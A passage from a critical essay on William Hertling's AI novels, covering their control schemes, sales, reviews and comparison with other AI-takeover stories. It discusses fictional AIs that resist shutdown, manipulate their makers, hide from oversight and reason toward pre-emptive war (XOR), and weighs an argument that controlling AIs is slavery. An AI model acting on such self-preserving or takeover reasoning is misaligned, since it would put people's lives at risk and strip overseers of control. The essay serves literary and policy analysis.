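The ban gives XOR more reason to attack because it lowers the AIs' chance of surviving in peace. If XOR estimates that AIs have a 70% chance of surviving in peace and a 50% chance in war, it should wait. If new restrictions reduce the first figure to 40%, it should attack, even though its chances in war haven't improved. Restrictions can prevent this war only if they reduce the AIs' chances in war faster than their chances in peace. The ban does this badly because it freezes AIs in the United States, including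 friendly ones, while XOR keeps working elsewhere.

XOR also gives no weight to human lives in its comparison, and it treats peace as outside AIs' control, although they could negotiate it. The American government makes much the same mistake in dealing with AIs.

When the two curves cross, AIs in the African desert use the abundant sunlight to turn the ground into computronium, matter rearranged on a molecular scale to compute. They can now make their own hardware and electricity from sand and sunlight, so they no longer need human technicians, and that need had given ELOPe a practical reason to treat people well. In the very short war that follows, the two sides use nuclear weapons, electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that disable electronics) and nanobots.

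The group on Cortes Island has help from ELOPe, an AI that almost everyone believed dead. It had escaped decades earlier, so the shutdown of the Mesh was less complete than it seemed. Cat then has to decide whether to kill a large number of people to save humanity. Walker's review doesn't give away the last twist, but it hints that people can't beat the machines and must join them, that the solution lies outside "the system", and that survival may require forgetting. The survivors probably continue as uploaded minds that no longer remember what happened. Readers on Goodreads variously found the ending beautiful, hopeful and morally troubling.

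### Shutdown, reputation and prohibition

Each sequel relies on a different way of controlling AI.

| Control | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | A single supplier of routers and a password that no AI has found | It destroys friendly AIs and the network people rely on, and ELOPe still escapes |
| Reputation | Honest observation, AIs that want others' approval, and public support | Adam hides, and the public abandons the system after Miami |
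| Prohibition | Enforcement in every country and on every powerful computer | XOR grows abroad, while AIs that behaved well lose their reward for it |

Shutdown is the only one that stops an attack already under way, but it is hard to use twice. After 2025, any AI that knows some history will look for a hidden switch and have a reason to disable it or strike first. Even so, in March 2015 Hertling discussed an internet kill switch with Danaylov as one way to reduce the danger from AI.

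A ban on AI becomes harder to enforce as computers improve. In the middle case of Hertling's 2012 forecast, a single personal computer could run a human-level AI by 2040, so a government in 2045 would have to police private homes as well as data centres. In another post, Hertling estimated that his living room could eventually hold 100,000 computers the size of a stick of chewing gum, each 2,000 times as powerful as a 2014 computer. He equated these to two million 2014 computers, but the correct figure is 200 million, which would make a ban even harder to enforce.

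Reputation works best of the three. It gives AIs a reason to cooperate, and it lasts for years and survives Adam. It still needs force behind it, because reputation can't restrain an AI that no longer cares what others think.

### Precaution or slavery

Walker thinks the ban is an overreaction driven by irrational fear. He objects to the economic collapse and to the loss of the uploaded people, many of them brilliant, and he says the AIs that are still permitted are slaves.

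The order of events weakens part of Hertling's case against the ban, which he presents as a panicked response to a threat that Cat had already defeated. The ban follows the loss of an American city and comes eighteen years after a much weaker AI nearly destroyed civilisation in a day without knowing what it was doing. A government that had just bombed Miami could reasonably doubt that it would stop the next outbreak in time. An emergency halt to the most powerful systems seems defensible on those grounds, but a long ban that treats every AI as an enemy and starves people is much harder to justify.

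Walker's argument about slavery also applies to the aim of keeping AIs under human control however intelligent they become. In his review of *The Last Firewall*, he argues that if AIs are our equals or superiors, forbidding them to act on their own priorities is slavery, and that one of them may eventually ask, "By what right?"

The argument depends on whether AIs have interests that control can harm. Intelligence alone doesn't settle this, as Walker's own example of Watson showed. The AIs in the novels fairly clearly do have such interests, because they form friendships, fear shutdown and remember abilities that the limits have taken away. The ban also freezes some minds that were once human.

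Even so, limiting someone's power is different from owning them. Surgeons and pilots aren't slaves because they need licences. The Institute's rules could be fair too if AIs had a real say in making them, and peer reputation gives them at least some say. The American ban goes further by requiring AIs to obey human commands, so Walker's word fits it. The government could have limited AIs' computing power without demanding obedience, and that would have addressed most of the danger it feared after Miami.

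## Who read the novels and where they stand among AI takeover stories

Walker was a programmer who had co-founded the software company Autodesk, so he was a fairly typical admirer of these books. Hertling came to see "computer programmers and geeks" as his core audience, according to *The Savvy Self-Publisher*, a profile in *Poets & Writers* (Englander, 2015). He had first tried to reach science fiction readers through publishers, but they all turned him down. One editor said he liked singularity stories, but not this one. Hertling took a writing class, expanded the manuscript from 27,000 words to nearly 70,000, and received more rejections. Then he met a self-published author who was paying his rent with royalties, and decided to publish the book himself.

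### Finding readers

*Avogadro Corp* sold about 150 copies in its first month, half of them to strangers. Hertling offered a free Kindle Fire tablet to one of the people who did most to promote it, under rules that excluded "robots and artificial intelligences under 21". He gave away a second tablet when Jason Glaspey, who was well known among Portland's start-ups, decided to review the book for the local technology site Silicon Florist.

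Hertling also tested his advertising, using Facebook ads aimed at fans of similar authors. The ads sold more books when they led to his own website instead of Amazon, and when he aimed them at fans of less famous writers. He sent copies to the chief executives of a hundred start-ups, hoping they would influence other people. He sold only a handful of books at science fiction conventions, and he never hired a publicist because he couldn't measure what one achieved.

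Hertling's biggest boost came from Brad Feld, an investor he had never met. Feld runs the venture capital firm Foundry Group and co-founded Techstars, which trains and funds new companies. He later read *The Turing Exception* in manuscript. Friends had recommended *Avogadro Corp* to him, and he mentioned it in a talk and then in a blog post, *Book: Avogadro Corp* (2012). He wrote that the novel described in solid technical detail problems that would affect people by 2015, if not sooner. Hertling was delighted that Feld had read the thriller as a forecast. Hertling's website traffic and sales jumped that Saturday morning.

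Hertling then offered Feld a guest article on how to predict the future. It appeared that June, dozens of sites reprinted it (Hertling 2012), and it raised sales again. By the following year he was selling 2,000 books a month, and later about 2,500.

By late 2015 the four novels had sold more than 60,000 copies in total. The monthly figures probably describe good months, because steady sales at those rates from the start of 2013 to September 2015 would already come to about 70,000. There were fewer readers than copies sold, since many people bought more than one volume. If every buyer had bought all four, there would have been about 15,000 buyers. The sales were enough for Hertling to cut his day job to part-time, but the readership was small for a series that investors were recommending to one another.

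A literary agent eventually offered to represent Hertling and wanted to aim the books at science fiction readers in general. They discussed it for about nine months and gave up. When the fourth novel came out, he still had no publisher and described himself as "entirely dependent on the word of mouth".

### Endorsements from the technology industry

In *Book: A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), Feld called Hertling and Daniel Suarez, author of the thriller *Daemon*, geniuses of "near-term science fiction" and required reading for entrepreneurs. A year later he ranked *The Last Firewall* equal with *Daemon* at the top of his list, ahead of William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*. He still admired Gibson and Stephenson but thought their books had become too abstract and showed too little feeling for the characters.

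Feld's first post is the best evidence of how a stranger in the industry reacted to the novels. By the time of *The Last Firewall* he was reading drafts, and he appears in that book as a minor character. Harper Reed, the chief technology officer of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, also read the book early and endorsed it. Hertling recalled that either Feld or Reed couldn't work out what kinds of vehicle existed in 2035. The book was nearly finished, so Hertling added a single sentence in which Cat notices ground cars, hover cars and flying cars as she crosses a street. Ben Huh, who ran the humour company Cheezburger, praised both *The Last Firewall* and *The Turing Exception*.

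Feld and Hertling appeared on stage together at a conference on science fiction and entrepreneurship at the University of Colorado's law school. In Silicon Flatirons' *What Entrepreneurs Can Learn from Sci-Fi*, an interview previewing the event, the interviewee said that people who know AI respect Hertling's thoughts on the singularity. Feld also shared Hertling's non-fiction. When Elon Musk warned about AI in 2014, Feld quoted Hertling's response at length and called it balanced.

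### Awards and one doubtful honour

*Avogadro Corp* won the gold award for adult science fiction in the 2011 Foreword INDIES, a competition for independently published books, according to Foreword Reviews. *The Last Firewall* won a bronze medal in 2014 in the Independent Publisher awards, a similar competition.

The Libertarian Futurist Society gives the Prometheus Award to novels that favour freedom. *A.I. Apocalypse* was one of twelve nominees in 2013 but not one of the five finalists, according to the society's *Prometheus Award Finalists Announced* (2013). In *Prometheus Award Finalists* (2013), Hertling wrote that the book "didn't make the cut" and that some of the finalists were among his favourite novels of the year. Author Wars, a database of books, also lists a nomination for *The Turing Exception*, without a year. If that is right, the novel was not a finalist, because it is not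 among the five in Locus' *2016 Prometheus Award Finalists* (2016), which include *Apex* by Hertling's old debating partner Ramez Naam.

According to a 2019 speaker biography on a University of Colorado site, Hertling's books are required reading in a US Air Force course called Future Combat Strategy. The biography doesn't identify the school, the instructor or the books, which could include his later thrillers about data and privacy. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, so the claim needs confirmation from the Air Force.

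### What critics disliked

Hertling paid a creative writing student about $250 to copyedit *Avogadro Corp*, and admits that the first printed edition contained "tons of errors". Amazon reviewers complained about them for two years. He spent the winter of 2013–14 revising the book with a professional editor and copyeditor, then published a second edition. One early reviewer called it "Good, but not Stephenson-good", and Hertling was pleased to be compared to Stephenson.

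Better editing didn't satisfy everybody. Warwick had greatly enjoyed the first two novels despite thinking neither particularly well written, but called *The Last Firewall* a disappointment and gave it three out of five. Its heroine is sometimes nineteen and sometimes twenty, and one character's wound moves between his leg and his arm. The dialogue includes untranslated Japanese words, and almost everyone eats Japanese food wherever they are. Warwick concluded that Hertling should have hired an editor. Hertling had hired one, and the book had also gone through copyediting and two rounds of proofreading, which makes the mistakes harder to excuse. He later conceded that the writing in the first two novels wasn't as good as he had wanted.

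Howitt reviewed *Avogadro Corp* for the Cybersecurity Canon, a list of books for security professionals that includes a hall of fame. He did not recommend it for the hall of fame and gave no reason, but he called it an excellent novel with accurate security details and bought the sequel as soon as he had finished.

Reviewers disagreed most about plausibility. In a review on Fourmilab, Walker praised Hertling for getting life in a high-tech company just right and for making a takeover by email believable. Other readers told Hertling that the story stretched their idea of what was possible, which shocked him because he had tried to keep it as realistic as he could. In an essay for Danaylov's website, *The Value of Science Fiction in Understanding the Singularity* (2014), he attributed this reaction to a lack of experience with science fiction. Regular readers of the genre, he argued, accept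 a spaceship and ask what living on one would be like, while newcomers have trouble accepting the spaceship itself.

This may explain some of the doubts, especially since his marketing brought in people who seldom read science fiction. It doesn't explain the objection of Bendiken, who accepted the premise but found the later events in the story ludicrous. Real developments since then have done more than the essay to make the premise plausible. By 2019 Howitt thought many of the book's predictions had already come true, and his examples included Duplex, a Google system that booked restaurant tables by phone in a convincing human voice. There is little newer commentary. A blog review, *Avogadro Corp. (2011)* (2024), praises the book's "realistic portrayal of AI development", but only in general terms.

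### Other stories of AI takeover

Howitt thought *Avogadro Corp* differed from *Neuromancer* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in its connection to the present day. Other stories are closer to Hertling's. Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* collects stories about robots that must obey three built-in laws, and David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* follows a computer that fights being switched off. Two later works come from people who write about AI as a real danger. The essayist Gwern Branwen published the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022, and a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025.

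| Work | Where the AI comes from | How it gains power | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I, Robot* (1950) | A company builds it to obey three laws | People trust it to run the world economy | It quietly steers humanity for its own good |
| *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) | A company builds it and a psychologist raises it | It persuades and outmanoeuvres the company's managers | It secures its own survival |
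| *Daemon* (2006) | A game designer leaves it running when he dies | It sends messages, makes calls and recruits followers | It survives the attempts to stop it |
| Branwen's story (2022) | A training run at a technology company goes wrong | It breaks into computers and copies itself | It destroys humanity |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | A company uses AIs to build better AIs | It wins the government's trust and gains robots and factories | It kills almost everyone, or people slow down and keep control |

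*When HARLIE Was One* has the plot closest to *Avogadro Corp*'s. In both, a company is about to cancel an AI project, the AI saves itself by influencing the people in charge, and the researcher closest to it is called David. Gerrold's novel also contains one of the first computer viruses in fiction, forty years before Phage. But HARLIE can argue for his life with the psychologist, whereas nobody at Avogadro knows there is anything to argue with. The resemblance may well be a coincidence, since Danaylov lists Gibson, Stross, Cory Doctorow and Walter Jon Williams as Hertling's influences, but not Gerrold.

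Hertling did know *Daemon*, which he called "mind-blowingly good". Suarez's program acts on the real world through texts, emails and phone calls, much as ELOPe does. But Suarez's program carries out what its dead designer planned, whereas David Ryan only wanted more servers and didn't plan what ELOPe did.

There is better evidence that Warwick Collins's novel *Computer One* influenced Hertling. In his 2014 essay, written while he was drafting *The Turing Exception*, he recommended it for its argument that AIs would probably try to wipe out humans pre-emptively, which is nearly XOR's reasoning. He doesn't say that Collins's novel shaped his own, but he clearly had its argument in mind.

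Feld read *I, Robot* around the same time as *The Turing Exception*. Asimov's stories run to about 2057, roughly a decade after Hertling's. Feld compared the three laws with Hertling's reputation system as two ways of governing machines, both of which eventually break down. The laws are built into each robot, so they work even when nobody is watching, but their wording has to cover every case in advance. Reputation can adapt to new cases, but only if someone sees what the machine does. Hertling blogged about a convention panel on the ethics of AI, where one point was that Asimov spent most of his time writing stories about how such laws fail.

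Feld also thought that Asimov left humans "solidly in control", which is hard to reconcile with the book's final story. In that story, the machines that manage the economy have begun to sideline people who oppose them, gently and for everyone's benefit, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin approves. The ending of *Avogadro Corp* is very similar, although Asimov's machines, unlike Hertling's, have a law against harming people.

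The biggest difference between Hertling's early novels and the newer scenarios is how the AI originates. Wayland (2012), who reviewed the first two books for the Libertarian Futurist Society, noted that both AIs arise by accident and that real scientists might be trying to create one on purpose. Someone on the convention panel had objected more bluntly that AI would not just arise on the internet out of "random bits" while companies like IBM were spending fortunes to build it. In *AI 2027*, the company wants an extremely capable AI and gets one, but fails to give it the right goals. That is closer to how AI has developed, and to Hertling's view in the exchange with Naam that people would build strong AI on purpose.

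The accident helps a novelist because nobody at Avogadro is looking for a dangerous AI. The characters in *AI 2027*, by contrast, have safety researchers and warning signs, and the outcome depends on whether anyone acts on them. Hertling's series covers the thirty years after the first takeover, including licences, unemployment and a political backlash, while Branwen's story is over very quickly.

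These similarities don't show that Branwen or Kokotajlo's group drew on Hertling. AIs that copy themselves, seek computing power and deceive their makers had long been common in writing about AI safety, and all these writers could have found the ideas there.

### The dangers Hertling thought likely

In late 2014, after Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon, Hertling listed five ways he thought AI could do harm. He agreed with Musk that the risk was real but did not expect it to take the form of armed robots, "despite the fiction I write". The table pairs each danger with the closest events in the novels.

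| Danger | Hertling's example | Nearest event in the novels |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A bug that shuts down the power grid | The runaway nanotechnology in Miami |
| Side effect of a goal | A mining robot that digs up the foundations of buildings | ELOPe's campaign to make its project succeed |
| Complex interaction | Trading programs that nearly bring down the markets | The trade and wars of the Phage tribes |
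| Decision by an AI | An AI that sees humans as a threat, or is angry | Adam's bid for power and XOR's war |
| Attack by people | Terrorists with nanotechnology that AI made possible | The Russian mob's demand for a new virus |

He pointed out that accidents and complex interactions had already happened and didn't require human-level AI. He worried about their speed and scale. A doctor who makes bad decisions may harm a few dozen patients, but a medical AI with the same fault, installed in every hospital, could harm hundreds of thousands. In a companion post he asked how many people would freeze if home heating failed one winter, and what people in cities would eat once their three-day supply of food ran out. The first half of *A.I. Apocalypse*, with its stalled food deliveries, is therefore the part of the series closest to his fears.

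All four novels include armed machines, from the robots on ELOPe's barges to XOR's nanobots. But Hertling wrote in the companion post that, compared with the likelier risks, a superintelligent AI's robots killing all of humanity didn't "even seem worth talking about." His editor had *The Turing Exception*, which includes a war over whether humans will survive, that week.

Hertling had noticed that people who said AI posed no risk often meant only that today's technology wouldn't produce a superintelligence like Skynet in the *Terminator* films and wipe everyone out. Even if they were right, AI could still cause blackouts, manipulate people or murder particular people who got in its way. His essay earlier that year had argued that fiction teaches people about AI without their feeling lectured. If so, fiction can also teach them to look for the wrong danger, and his own battle scenes may have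 added to the confusion he was trying to clear up.

His dismissal of extinction is less convincing. The likelier disasters deserve more attention than they get in films, but an unlikely one can matter more if it is large enough and nobody can recover from it. Hertling reasoned this way himself in the same post, where he wrote that waiting for strong AI before discussing its risks would be like refusing to build asteroid defences until an asteroid was clearly on its way. A large asteroid strike is very unlikely in any given century, but people prepare for it because of the damage it would do.
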